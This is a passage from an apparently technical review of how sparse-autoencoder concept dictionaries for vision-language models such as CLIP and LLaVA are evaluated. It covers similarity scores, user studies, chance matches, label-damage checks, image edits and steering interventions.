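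With SigLIP2 as the judge of monosemanticity in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an ordinary autoencoder's multimodal neurons at layer 5 scored 0.510 on images and 0.872 on text. Liao and colleagues suggest that monosemantic concepts are inherently harder to learn for images, but SigLIP2 might instead give pairs of texts higher similarity than pairs of images, whatever their content. They don't report scores for randomly chosen images and text, which would help separate these explanations.

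The useful range of cosine similarity can be narrow when comparing images with text. In the CLIP space used by *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, a representative image of each ImageNet class had an average cosine similarity of 0.283 with its own class name and 0.185 with a random one, a difference of only 0.098. Because of small gaps like this, Shen and colleagues call for a more comprehensive evaluation.

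VL-SAE's results look better against this range than they do as raw numbers. On OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, its within-neuron similarity exceeds its between-neuron similarity by 0.0985, which is about the difference in similarity between a correct class name and a random one. For the standard autoencoder, the difference is 0.0202, about a fifth as large. The comparison with class names is rough because the judges may differ and cosines between averages tend to be higher than cosines between single samples.

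The judge's independence also matters. A dictionary for ViT-H/14 has an advantage when ViT-H/14 is the judge, and this advantage may partly extend to dictionaries for the other OpenCLIP models, which were trained on similar data with the same objective. LLaVA may not be a fully independent judge either, because it uses a CLIP vision encoder.

Kaushik and colleagues require the scoring model to be separate from the model being described. They score dictionaries for CLIP ViT-B/16 with CLIP RN-50, which has a different architecture. But OpenAI trained both on the same collection of image-caption pairs, so the scoring model is only partly independent. DINOv2 is less similar to CLIP, but it can't process captions. For a cross-modal entry, a reasonable compromise would be to score the images with DINOv2, score the captions with a text-only model, and compare the two with several unrelated vision-language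 models.

### What people say about the entries

Shen and colleagues also asked people to judge the entries. They randomly selected 100 concepts from each of three dictionaries: VL-SAE, a standard shared autoencoder, and a pair of separate autoencoders for images and captions. Ten participants repeatedly compared one concept from each dictionary and chose the one with the highest quality.

| Dictionary | Share of choices, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | Share of choices, LLaVA 1.5 |
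|---|---|---|
| Separate autoencoders | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Standard shared autoencoder | 33.5 | 35.8 |
| VL-SAE | 65.9 | 64.1 |

This is good evidence that people prefer VL-SAE's entries, and it doesn't depend on a judging encoder. The lead is also too large to come from the choice of concepts, because with 100 independent sets of three, the standard error of VL-SAE's share on OpenCLIP would be about 4.7 points.

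But participants had to choose one of the three entries, so we can't tell whether they thought any of them was good. VL-SAE could win two-thirds of the comparisons if most of its entries were excellent and the competing entries were decent, or if most of its entries were poor and the competing entries were worse. We also can't tell how large the difference was in a typical comparison, because a slight preference and an overwhelming one both count as one point.

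The entries in a comparison also stood for different concepts. A participant may have found a "happy new year" poster easier to recognise than an abstract pattern, even if both neurons were equally monosemantic. The separate autoencoders were bound to score worse, because neurons with the same number in each don't correspond. Matching the neurons by correlation first would have made them a stronger baseline.

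A study would be more informative if it let participants reject all three entries, or if it asked them, for each entry, whether the images share a concept, whether the captions share one, and whether the two concepts are the same. Participants could then recognise a neuron that responds to both dogs and invoices as mixed, even if its entry was the best of the three.

The user study in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* tested whether people agree with the monosemanticity score. Each question showed the top 16 images for each of two neurons and asked which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. The researchers put 1,000 such questions to 71 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and took the majority of three answers to each.

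Agreement depended on how far apart the two neurons' scores were. The researchers grouped the questions by the difference in score under DINOv2, then checked the majority answers against the scores from both judges. These are five of the nine groups:

| Difference in score (DINOv2) | Agreement with DINOv2's ranking | Agreement with CLIP's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 56% | 60% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 71% | 74% |
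| 0.4–0.5 | 85% | 87% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 94% | 94% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 100% | 100% |

People nearly always agree with the score when the difference is large, but they do only slightly better than chance when it is below 0.1. For the widest difference, the paper's main text reports 93.5% agreement, while its appendix reports 100%. The paper estimates 79.0% agreement over the whole range, assuming that differences are spread evenly.

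DINOv2 and CLIP scores match human judgement about equally well, although their absolute values are very different. The choice of model therefore seems to matter less for ranking neurons than for interpreting a single score. However, the same difference between two scores doesn't mean the same thing for both models. A difference of 0.1 to 0.2 corresponded to 81% agreement when the questions were grouped by CLIP's scores, but only 66% when they were grouped by DINOv2's.

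The study validates the score as a measure of visual similarity, which is close to what participants judged. It provides less support for the score as a measure of single concepts. People asked which of two sets looks more similar should choose koalas over animals in general, just as the score does, although both are single concepts. Participants also saw only each neuron's top images, whereas the score covers the whole range of activations. The study didn't include captions, so the multimodal score has no comparable validation.

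### Descriptions written by models

Similarity scores don't say what an entry is about. Liao and colleagues therefore have language models describe each neuron and compare its concept in images with its concept in text. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each neuron, select images and captions that activate it, and mask everything except the active image patches and words. The masks keep a margin of one patch or word for context.
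2. Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, describes what each unmasked image region shows.
3. Qwen3-30B, a larger language model, summarises the image descriptions and, separately, the active text.
4. Qwen3-30B compares the two summaries and gives them a consistency score.

A simpler method is to show all the masked images to one vision-language model and ask what they have in common. The model then has to recognise partial objects, ignore stray patches and find a common theme all at once. At layer 5 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this method produced a usable summary for 66.4% of neurons, even with a 30-billion-parameter vision-language model, compared with 98.8% for the four-step method.

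Neuron 77862 shows how the four-step method's extra step, describing the images one at a time, can help the models find a common subject. The neuron's active captions repeatedly mention Big Ben, and both methods summarised them correctly. For the masked images, the direct method reported "no common characteristic", while the four-step method identified a tall, ornate clock tower with a pointed spire.

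The consistency results are much lower than the identification rate. Among neurons that Liao and colleagues class as multimodal, the two summaries agreed for only about a third. Their structured autoencoder, S2AE, raised this share at all four layers they tested, including the gain at layer 5 mentioned earlier. But it also reduced the share of neurons that were multimodal in the first place. Multiplying the two shares gives the proportion of all identified neurons that have consistent summaries:

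| Layer | Consistent among multimodal neurons, ordinary | Consistent among multimodal neurons, S2AE | Consistent among all identified neurons, ordinary | Consistent among all identified neurons, S2AE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29.4% | 33.7% | 22.7% | 24.3% |
| 10 | 32.7% | 36.6% | 25.2% | 17.6% |
| 15 | 32.2% | 34.8% | 21.9% | 14.1% |
| 20 | 30.8% | 31.9% | 20.2% | 17.5% |

At layers 10, 15 and 20, S2AE therefore has a smaller proportion of consistent cross-modal entries than the ordinary autoencoder. Its multimodal neurons are cleaner on average, perhaps partly because some of the less consistent ones have become image-only. The ordinary autoencoder may be the better choice at these layers for someone who wants as many cross-modal entries as possible.

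### Is an identified concept a correct one?

Liao and colleagues count a neuron as identified if the models can summarise its images, its text or both, even if the two summaries disagree. The paper presents neuron 47247 as an image neuron for pugs, but its text summary, given in a footnote, is "umpire". Neuron 5659 is a text neuron for Pomeranians, but its image summary is an urban skyline with text. Both neurons count as identified, though neither would be a correct entry in a cross-modal dictionary.

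A higher identification rate is an improvement only if the extra summaries are right. "No common characteristic" was clearly a failure for Big Ben, but it would be the correct answer for a neuron that fires on unrelated things. A method that almost always finds a theme would do worse on such neurons. Liao and colleagues don't report how many of the additional summaries people would accept, or how often the models find a theme in random sets of images.

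The selection of images also favours tidy concepts. The method ranks images by the neuron's activation multiplied by how well its active patches overlap with one region of grouped patches. This removes images with scattered activation, on the assumption that they are noise. In one example from the paper, a neuron for rice was active on a bowl of rice, on rice together with a table, and on a shelf background of a similar colour. The shelf image activated the neuron most strongly but had the poorest overlap. This ranking can therefore remove the shelf image, which is the best evidence that the neuron may respond to a colour.

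S2AE also uses regions of this kind in training, so it has an advantage when the same kind of region determines which images the models receive. Qwen3-VL-8B writes both the captions and the descriptions of the masked regions, which is a second source of bias. If it regularly misnames an object, the error appears in both modalities and can look like agreement.

The neuron for dogs and invoices could also pass this test. The language model might summarise both the neuron's images and its captions as "dogs and business documents". The neuron would then count as identified and consistent, because the comparison checks whether the two summaries match, not whether each describes a single concept. Asking the language model to list unrelated themes separately could reveal the problem.

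## Tests that tell a real concept from a spurious one

A neuron can score well on its top samples and still not stand for the concept in its label. An entry can go wrong in three main ways:

- The label is wrong, although the neuron may respond to something consistent.
- The neuron tracks a cue that usually accompanies the concept, such as a colour or a background.
- The entry comes from the autoencoder, the matching procedure or chance, and corresponds to nothing in the vision-language model.

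### A wrong label: the "hard rock" neuron

VL-SAE's "hard rock artist performs" neuron fires on almost every input, so its top caption is very little help in identifying what the neuron represents. Shen and colleagues found that it ranked second for the kitchen picture, between the neurons for a toaster and a gas stove. Dividing each neuron's activation by its average replaced it in the top five with "gas fueled rings on a domestic cooker" and left the other four in the same order.

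Here is how the division works, with invented numbers:

| Neuron | Share of inputs that activate it | Average activation | Activation on the kitchen | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always active | 100% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1 |
| Gas stoves | 1% | 0.010 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Toasters | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.90 | 900 |

The always-active neuron falls from first place to last, as intended. But the toaster neuron now scores nine times as high as the stove neuron, although its activation is lower. If VL-SAE's active neurons all have similar activations, as the distance formula suggests, dividing by average activation is almost the same as ranking neurons by how rarely they fire. A rare neuron that fires by mistake would then go to the top of the list.

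Reweighting also does not correct the dictionary entry, which still describes the neuron with a caption about hard rock. The neuron may respond to some very broad property, or it may be an artefact of the autoencoder, supplying a constant that the decoder adds to every reconstruction. For a neuron like this, the few inputs that do not activate it are probably more informative than the ones that activate it most.

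Always-active neurons also inflate any count of shared neurons. Suppose the same 20 neurons are always among the 256 active in the LLaVA dictionary. Any image and any caption then share at least 20 active neurons, whereas two random selections of 256 neurons would share about 2. Shen and colleagues list high-frequency neurons among VL-SAE's limitations and hope that later designs will spread activity more evenly.

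### An accompanying cue: the "rice" neuron

Liao and colleagues describe a rice neuron that fires most strongly on a shelf. Its label is sensible, but it may track a colour that rice usually has. In another of their examples, an ordinary autoencoder's best neuron for a hat also fired on parts of the wearer's black suit, and they suspect that colour explains this too.

The overlap filter ranks images by their average activation multiplied by their overlap with one region. The overlap is the number of patches in both the active area and the region, divided by the number in either. Suppose an image of a bowl of rice has an average activation of 2 and an overlap of 18/24, which gives it a score of 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. If an image of a shelf has an average activation of 3 but an overlap of only 10/60, its score is 3 × 10/60 = 0.5, so the bowl of rice ranks higher despite its lower activation.

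The filter hides this counterexample, and it also can't exclude a spurious cue that fills a distinct region of the image. For example, a white plate could activate a colour neuron over exactly the area of the plate, and the image would pass the filter with a high overlap. A researcher could use the filtered images to propose a label, then check the label on an unfiltered sample.

### Matches by chance

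Chance matters most when researchers search a large number of neuron pairs for the ones that fire together. Suppose an image dictionary and a caption dictionary have 8,192 neurons each, every neuron has a 1% chance of firing on an input, and no image neuron has any connection with any caption neuron. On 10,000 image-caption pairs, a given image neuron and a given caption neuron coactivate this often on average:

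10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

The number of coactivations closely follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, so the probability of eight or more is about 0.00001. With 8,192 × 8,192, or about 67 million, neuron pairs to search, about 690 would coactivate eight or more times by chance.

Raising the threshold to 13 coactivations lowers the expected number of chance pairs to 0.004. Another remedy is to retest the 690 pairs on 10,000 new image-caption pairs. The 690 should coactivate only about once each, and the expected number that reach eight again is 0.007.

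Eight coactivations at this firing rate correspond to a Pearson correlation of only about 0.07, if we count each neuron as simply on or off. Chance could not plausibly produce the 0.67 of the two baseball neurons in *Same Concept, Different Directions* if those neurons fire on 1% of inputs. Rare neurons are another matter:

| Firings of each neuron in 10,000 pairs | Coactivations | Correlation | Neuron pairs expected by chance |
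|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 | 8 or more | 0.07 or more | 690 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 27,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 6,700 |

In each row, all neurons in both dictionaries are assumed to fire equally often. If each neuron fires only once, thousands of unrelated pairs correlate perfectly. A high correlation is therefore convincing only when reported with the number of activations it is based on.

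One-to-one matching makes this worse because it assigns partners even to neurons that have none. In the example with unrelated dictionaries, 99% of image neurons would coactivate six or more times with at least one caption neuron, so the matching would look much better than the true average of one. *Same Concept, Different Directions* excludes only dead neurons from its matching.

The paper has far more data than the example, which removes most of the noise but doesn't give a partner to a neuron that lacks one. Across 3 million pairs, two unrelated neurons that each fire on 1% of inputs would coactivate about 30,000 × 0.01 = 300 times, give or take 17, so an eightfold excess would be practically impossible by chance.

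### Which tests researchers have run

Several tests can detect these failures, but the main papers on cross-modal dictionaries have used only some of them:

| Test | What it mainly detects | Use on cross-modal dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling all activation levels on new data | Wrong labels and accompanying cues | In an automatic score, but human checks by level only in vision |
| Shuffling captions or entries | Chance matches | Indirectly |
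| Using a randomly initialised model | Artefacts of the method or the data | None, but tried on language models |
| Retraining with other seeds | Accidents of training | Yes, and also on language models |
| Damaging the concept labels | Scores that miss errors | None, but tried on single-network explanations |
| Editing the image | Accompanying cues | None |

### Sampling all activation levels

A neuron's top samples can't show whether its label also fits its weaker activations. In Oikarinen and Weng's vision study, for example, labels fitted the top 0.1% of images much better than the top 5%.

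The closest cross-modal equivalent is the multimodal monosemanticity score that Kaushik and colleagues use. It covers every non-zero activation on 10,000 image-caption pairs that the autoencoder has not seen. At most 32 of the 8,192 neurons are active per input, so the average neuron fires on at most about 39 images and 39 captions.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1.0 on 10 beach images and 0.2 on 90 desert images, and all its captions are about beaches. The top ten images all match the captions. If the judging encoder gives beaches a cosine similarity of 1 with the captions and deserts 0, the full score is 10/(10 + 18) = 0.36. The deserts make up 90% of the images but only 64% of the weight, because the score still gives more weight to images with high activations. The score also doesn't show that deserts are the problem, since a broad concept could have the same score.

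People can check whether a neuron's proposed concept holds across its range of activations by dividing that range into bands and labelling a random sample of images from each, without knowing the concept's name. The sample can be fairly small. If 20 randomly chosen images from one band all show a beach, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of the images in that band fail to show one. With only five images, that limit rises to about 45%.

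### Shuffling the captions

To estimate how much coactivation would occur by chance, a researcher can randomly reassign the captions to the images and count the coactivations again. Shuffling keeps each neuron's firing rate on images and on captions but breaks the link between each image and its caption.

A neuron that fires on 95% of images and 95% of captions coactivates on about 90% of true pairs, but it does the same on shuffled pairs, so the high rate is not evidence of a shared concept. A beach neuron that fires on 1% of images and 1% of captions might coactivate on only 0.6% of true pairs, but that is 60 times the 0.01% expected by chance when the pairs are shuffled.

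For VL-SAE on OpenCLIP, the test has to shuffle image-caption pairs at evaluation. Shuffling them before training would be pointless because the autoencoder's loss handles images and captions separately. For methods that learn from pairs, including LLaVA's auxiliary autoencoder, shuffling is useful at either stage.

Shen and colleagues' between-neuron similarity is effectively a shuffled baseline for dictionary entries. VL-SAE's higher within-neuron similarity shows that its entries are better than random combinations on average, but it doesn't identify which entries are better. A test for a single entry would compare its images with the captions of, say, 1,000 other neurons and count how many fit better than its own captions.

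The separate autoencoders in *Same Concept, Different Directions* provide a similar baseline, since their retrieval scores were almost zero before matching and rose after it. The matches were based on correlations in CC3M but tested by retrieval on COCO, so matches that were accidents of CC3M would not help. Many of the matches must therefore be real, although a few forced ones would hardly affect the scores.

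The consistency rates that Liao and colleagues report would be easier to interpret with such a baseline. At layer 5, their language model judged the image and text summaries consistent (any score above zero) for 29.4% of an ordinary autoencoder's multimodal neurons. If it also accepted 10% of pairs whose summaries came from two different neurons, a good part of the 29.4% could be due to lenient judging.

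### Randomly initialised models

An autoencoder can find interpretable patterns in an untrained network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and had another model explain the neurons. In many settings, the explanations scored about as well as those for trained models.

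A network with random weights still preserves information about its input, so two sentences that contain the same word can have similar vectors, and a sparse autoencoder can assign that word a neuron. The neuron does respond to the word, but the pattern comes from the text, not from anything the model learned. A good explanation score is therefore weak evidence that a neuron reflects what the model learned in training.

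The same should apply to images. Photographs with similar colours and layouts could stay close together in a random vision encoder, so a neuron's top images might all show sunsets, or all show snow. But nothing in two random encoders would connect a photograph of snow with the word "snow". For a CLIP dictionary, a random model is therefore hard to beat on coherence within one modality but easy to beat on agreement between images and captions.

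LLaVA would be a more interesting case, because its auxiliary autoencoder learns from true image-caption pairs. It could learn some correspondences even from random features, as long as these preserve information about the images and captions. Running the whole VL-SAE procedure on a randomly initialised LLaVA would show how much cross-modal agreement the procedure can create by itself. If the random model scored nearly as well as the trained one, the dictionary would be weak evidence about LLaVA's own alignment, even if its entries looked good. Shen and colleagues do not report running this test.

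### Retraining with other seeds

Retraining with a different random seed tests whether a dictionary entry depends on the random initialisation. Many of the language-model neurons that Paulo and Belrose examined fail this test. The image and text dictionary in *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* had an average similarity of 0.16 between runs, although the average for the 512 neurons with the most energy was 0.92.

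The figure for all neurons, 0.16, is close to what we would expect from unrelated dictionaries. The comparison picks the best available partners, so even random directions would score above zero. Among 4,096 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, the closest to any given direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.13, and a one-to-one matching would lower the average only a little.

A neuron can fail this test and still stand for a real concept. Among the unstable neurons, the paper found coherent ones for yaks and Valentine's Day hearts. Such concepts are rare, so an autoencoder loses little by leaving them out, and different runs include different ones. Stable neurons tended to stand for concepts like "red" or "two women", which help reconstruct many inputs.

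A neuron that reappears in every training run can still have the wrong label. An always-active neuron has high energy and may well reappear each time, but that doesn't make "hard rock artist performs" a better label for it. A cue that only accompanies a concept can be just as stable, because every run trains on the same photographs of white rice.

The stability score of 0.92 mostly describes single-modality neurons, because they hold nearly all the energy. We don't know how stable the shared neurons are, and a cross-modal dictionary depends on them. A better test would report stability separately for neurons with modality scores near 0.5. It would also check that a matched neuron keeps both its images and its captions, since two dictionary vectors can point in the same direction while their neurons fire on different inputs.

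### Damaging the labels on purpose

A test is useful only if its score falls when the explanation gets worse. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and Weng checked whether common scores do this by damaging the labels that mark which inputs contain a concept. They removed correct labels in one check and added wrong ones in the other, and many of the scores barely changed.

Precision is the share of images activating the neuron that have the label, and recall is the share of labelled images that activate the neuron. Overlap is the number of images that both activate the neuron and have the label, divided by the number that do either. If a neuron fires on exactly the 100 images labelled "beach" in a set of 10,000, all three measures equal 1 for that label.

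| Labels | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (100 beaches) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Half of them removed | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 100 wrong ones added | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall doesn't notice the missing labels, and precision doesn't notice the extra ones. Overlap falls both times.

Looking at top-activating samples is a rough check of precision, so it can't detect a label that is too broad. The label "the outdoors" would pass for a beach neuron, because every image that activates the neuron also shows the outdoors. All the similarity scores for cross-modal entries have the same weakness, because they use only inputs that activate the neuron. They also can't detect whether the beach neuron fails to activate on half of all beach photographs.

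A similar check on the cross-modal scores themselves is easy to do on paper. Give a neuron 100 captions about dogs, and let a judging encoder without a modality gap assign perpendicular vectors to different subjects. Then replace 50 of the captions with captions about 50 other subjects. The average caption still points almost entirely towards dogs, because the wrong captions point in 50 different directions:

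within-neuron similarity = 50 / √(50² + 50) = 0.99

When half of the captions are wrong, Shen and colleagues' score drops by only 0.01, while the score that compares images and captions one pair at a time falls from 1.0 to 0.5. The numbers would differ with a real judging encoder, which has a modality gap and doesn't give different subjects perpendicular vectors. Researchers could still run the same check on any trained dictionary before relying on its scores.

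### Removing the object and keeping the background

More samples can't help distinguish a concept from a cue that always appears with it. If every photograph of rice in the dataset shows white rice in a bowl on a table, then rice, whiteness and table settings all explain the neuron's activations equally well. To find out which one the neuron responds to, someone has to make photographs that show each without the others.

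| Photograph | If the neuron tracks rice | If it tracks whiteness | If it tracks table settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| White rice in a dark bowl on a table | Active | Active | Active |
| The same bowl and table without the rice | Silent | Silent | Active |
| The same scene with the rice dyed green | Active | Silent | Active |
| White rice on a plain dark background | Active | Active | Silent |
| A white shelf | Silent | Active | Silent |

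The most common edit removes the object and keeps the background. This rules out table settings but not whiteness, because removing the rice also removes its colour. The dyed rice and the shelf are needed to distinguish rice from whiteness.

Image edits can give misleading results in several ways. The neuron may respond to traces left by the software that fills in the missing area, so a fair comparison also edits a patch of the same size elsewhere in the picture. With TopK, a neuron can become inactive only because the edit raised the scores of other neurons. Comparing raw scores before TopK avoids this. For LLaVA, where the dictionary uses an average over all image tokens, removing a small object may hardly change the input, so an unchanged activation would be weak evidence that the neuron does not respond to the object.

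Captions need matching edits. "A bowl of white rice" can become "a bowl of green rice" or "a white shelf". If the neuron responds to the colour white in images but to the word "rice" in captions, it links an appearance with the name of something that often has it. Its top samples would still look consistent in both modalities, and every similarity score could be high.

Neither Shen and colleagues nor Liao and colleagues report edits of this kind. Liao and colleagues use masks that show where in an image a neuron fires. The masks help researchers guess the cue, but a mask over rice doesn't show whether the neuron responds to the rice itself or only to its white color.

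### A sound entry can expose a misleading cue

So far, we have treated a misleading cue as a fault in the neuron, but sometimes the neuron works correctly and the problem is that a model relies on the cue. Kaushik and colleagues' test with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, shows why we should distinguish these cases.

If θ is the direction that their blonde-hair classifier learned, its score for a photograph x is roughly a sum over the dictionary's neurons:

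θ · x ≈ h₁(d₁ · θ) + h₂(d₂ · θ) + … + hₙ(dₙ · θ)

Each neuron contributes its activation hᵢ multiplied by dᵢ · θ, which measures how closely its dictionary vector aligns with the classifier. For each autoencoder, the researchers listed the names of the seven neurons with the highest dᵢ · θ. The standard autoencoder's list included "cactus", while the masked group-sparse autoencoder's list mostly named blonde women and girls.

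These lists ignore the activations, so the neurons with odd names may have little effect on the classifier. A neuron with a high dᵢ · θ contributes nothing to the classification of a portrait that doesn't activate it. It may also be on the list by chance, because a ranking has a top seven even if none of the neurons is related to hair. Among 8,192 random directions in CLIP's 512 dimensions, the closest to θ would have a cosine similarity of about 0.17. Training the classifier on shuffled hair labels and repeating the procedure would show how high the top neurons can score by chance.

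Looking at when the neurons fire would then separate several cases:

| Entry and what we might find | Does the neuron fit its label? | Does it affect the classifier on portraits? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cactus", active on pale hair | No | Yes | The label is wrong |
| "Cactus", active only on cacti | Yes | No | A sound entry, irrelevant to portraits |
| "Blonde woman", active on blonde women | Yes | Yes | A sound entry and a possible fault in the classifier |

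Kaushik and colleagues blame the odd names on the naming step, which uses a dictionary shared by images and text. If they are right, "cactus" is the wrong label for the neuron, but they don't report what activates it.

The "blonde woman" entry needs no correction. If the classifier relies on gender to recognise hair colour, the entry is useful because it shows this, and removing it as "spurious" would hide the problem.

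But the entry's high rank doesn't prove that the classifier uses gender. Let (1, 0) be the direction for blonde hair and (0, 1) the direction for women, with (0, −1) for men. A "blonde woman" vector is then (0.71, 0.71) and a "blonde man" vector (0.71, −0.71). Compare a classifier that uses only hair with one that also uses gender:

| Classifier direction | "Blonde woman" | "Blonde man" | "Woman", any hair |
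|---|---|---|---|
| Hair only: (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Hair and gender: (0.89, 0.45) | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.45 |

The "blonde woman" neuron scores highly whether or not the classifier uses gender. Evidence that it does would be a gap between the scores for blonde women and blonde men, or a positive score for a neuron that responds to women regardless of their hair. If the dictionary has no neuron for blonde men, perhaps because they are rare in the training images and captions, the list of high-scoring concepts will include only women even if the classifier doesn't use gender.

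Earlier work on CelebA had already established that gender is a false cue for blonde hair, so the researchers' interpretation is plausible. Without that knowledge, the list would only be a reason to measure the classifier's errors on blond men and dark-haired women. If those errors confirmed the problem, the fault would be in the classifier trained on CelebA's labels. That classifier could combine hair and gender even if CLIP represented them along completely separate directions, as in the example.

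## Testing concepts by changing them

Coactivation can't show whether a neuron influences what LLaVA writes. To find out, a researcher has to change the neuron's activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes in the way expected from the concept.

### What a sound intervention needs

Setting neuron k to a chosen value α changes the reconstruction by a multiple of its dictionary vector:

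change in x̂ = (α − hₖ)dₖ

An intervention tests a neuron's dictionary vector, whereas the neuron's top-activating samples depend on the encoder. A label can therefore fit those samples even if the dictionary vector has some other effect. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) similarly distinguishes labels for when a feature is active from labels for what it causes. In VL-SAE, each neuron has one dictionary vector for images and another for text, so an intervention on images doesn't test the text vector.

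A researcher who expects that raising the beach neuron's activation will make LLaVA mention a beach should write down that prediction before the test, because it is easy to find a label that fits a changed poem afterwards. They should also try several activation levels, including ones the neuron reaches on real images, since a very high level can produce a representation unlike that of any real input.

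Researchers also need to make an equally large change to an unrelated neuron as a control. Suppose LLaVA mentions a beach in 2% of its answers normally, in 40% after they change the beach neuron, and in 30% after they change the control neuron. Most of the increase is then not specific to the beach neuron. They should also check for side effects, such as garbled text or a failure to describe the rest of the picture. The unedited comparison should pass through the autoencoder too, because imperfect reconstruction can change the answer by itself.

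### Steering LLaVA through its vision encoder

The pencil neuron in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* comes from an autoencoder trained on image tokens from layer 22 of CLIP's vision encoder. The researchers inserted the autoencoder between that encoder and LLaVA's language model, which they left unchanged, and set one neuron to the same value on every image token.

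As the neuron's value rose, the love poem turned from love and the white image to the attributes of pencils, and finally to pencils alone. Negative values had the opposite effect. When the researchers lowered a "knife" neuron for a photograph of a cutting board, LLaVA first called the knives wooden utensils and then left them out. It also called a laptop a computer monitor before leaving it out. The descriptions still included the board, the strawberries and a pencil holder, which is good evidence against general damage. However, a negative value also adds the opposite of the dictionary vector, so setting the neuron to zero would test removal more directly.

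For a larger test, the researchers asked LLaVA to describe an image in exactly one word and set neurons to 100, one at a time. They then measured the similarity in CLIP's space between the answer and the neuron's 16 top images:

| Input | Neurons steered | Similarity without steering | Similarity with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A white image | 1,000 | 0.212 | 0.259 |
| 1,000 ImageNet photographs | 10 | 0.211 | 0.263 |

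The paper reports an improvement of about 22%, based on the ratio of the two scores. Steering covers about half the range between the scores for random class names (0.185) and correct ones (0.283), so the effect looks larger by that measure.

These figures compare steered answers with unsteered ones but do not test steered answers against a mismatched neuron. The unsteered answers are unrelated to the neuron, yet they score higher than random class names, so some words seem to fit many images fairly well. Part of steering's effect may come from replacing one generic word with another that fits better. Researchers could check this without new answers from LLaVA by scoring each steered answer against the top images of a different neuron. An average near 0.21 would show that the effect is specific to the neuron.

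The 1,000 neurons were also the first of about 65,000 in a nested autoencoder. They all belong to its smallest group, which tends to hold broader concepts, so the test provides little evidence about the more specific neurons that make up most of the dictionary.

Steering can also be used to label a neuron. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) changes one neuron in a vision encoder's autoencoder while the model receives an empty image, then asks the language model what it sees. The explanations improved with larger language models and were best when the method also used the images that activate the neuron most. A label obtained this way describes the effect of changing the neuron, so the same intervention can't also test the label independently.

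### From captions to images

A more demanding test of a cross-modal entry is to choose the neuron in one modality and change it in the other. *Same Concept, Different Directions* did this for the 80 object categories in COCO, using its separate, matched autoencoders:

1. Compare each text neuron's average activation on captions that mention an object, such as a dog, with its average on random captions that don't. Choose the neuron with the largest difference.
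2. Take the dictionary vector of the matching image neuron.
3. Add this vector to the CLIP representations of 100 test images without a dog.
4. Rank all the test images by their similarity to each changed representation, and check whether the top ones contain dogs.

The paper scores the rankings in two ways. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first correct image, and average precision accounts for every correct image. If the correct images are in positions 1 and 4, the reciprocal rank is 1 and the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. The matched autoencoders did best on both scores, ahead of the versions trained with alignment penalties. The paper shows these results in a chart without exact values, so the size of the lead is hard to judge.

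The captions determine the neuron before anyone changes an image, so the prediction is fixed in advance. The comparison with rival autoencoders is a partial control, because it shows that some dictionary vectors work better than others. Adding the vector of a random image neuron would show how often the method finds the target by chance, which could be common for objects that appear in many photographs.

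The scores also ignore what happens to the rest of the image. Suppose the source image is (1, 0) and the dog vector is (0, 1):

| Dose | Similarity to the source | Similarity to dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

At a dose of 3, the method would reliably retrieve images of dogs, but little of the source image would remain. COCO's labels also cover the other objects, so researchers could check whether a street scene steered towards "dog" retrieves images of dogs in streets. Even this check would measure only distances in CLIP's space, so it would not show whether a later layer uses the direction.

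Qin and colleagues connected their sparse version of CLIP to the language model Llama 3.1 8B and used the text encoder to find the units that respond most to a label. For each image, they set the correct label's units to zero and raised those of another ImageNet label, chosen at random. The generated text moved closer to the new label as they changed more units or raised them further. Choosing the new labels at random is a useful safeguard, because a general disturbance is unlikely to push each answer towards a different assigned label. At high strengths the answers became corrupted, so the strength needs an upper limit.

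Dhimoïla and colleagues measured one kind of side effect directly. They added the representation of a text edit to the representation of an image. For example, adding "is not red but blue" to an image of a ruby should give a sapphire. The edit also adds text-only content, which moves the result away from real images. When they kept only the edit's shared neurons, a score for this displacement fell in all six models, from 0.86–0.99 to 0.61–0.77, and retrieval on a fashion benchmark did not get worse. This supports the shared neurons as a group, but it doesn't test any single neuron's label.

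### Adding concept similarity to classification

Shen and colleagues use VL-SAE to improve two tasks, and they present the gains as better alignment at the level of concepts. The simpler task is zero-shot classification, in which OpenCLIP chooses the class name most similar to a photograph without training on those classes. They add the similarity of the two sparse codes to the usual score:

score = cos(xᵥ, xₜ) + α cos(hᵥ, hₜ)

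For example, a photograph might have a similarity of 0.30 to "cat" and 0.29 to "fox", while its codes have similarities of 0.20 and 0.35 to the same words. With α at 0.1, the totals are 0.320 and 0.325, so the answer changes to "fox".

Mean accuracy over 14 datasets rose for all four models:

| OpenCLIP model | Original | α = 0.1 throughout | α chosen for each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 68.7 | not reported | 69.5 |
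| ViT-B/16 | 69.8 | not reported | 70.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 72.2 | 72.4 | 72.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.8 |

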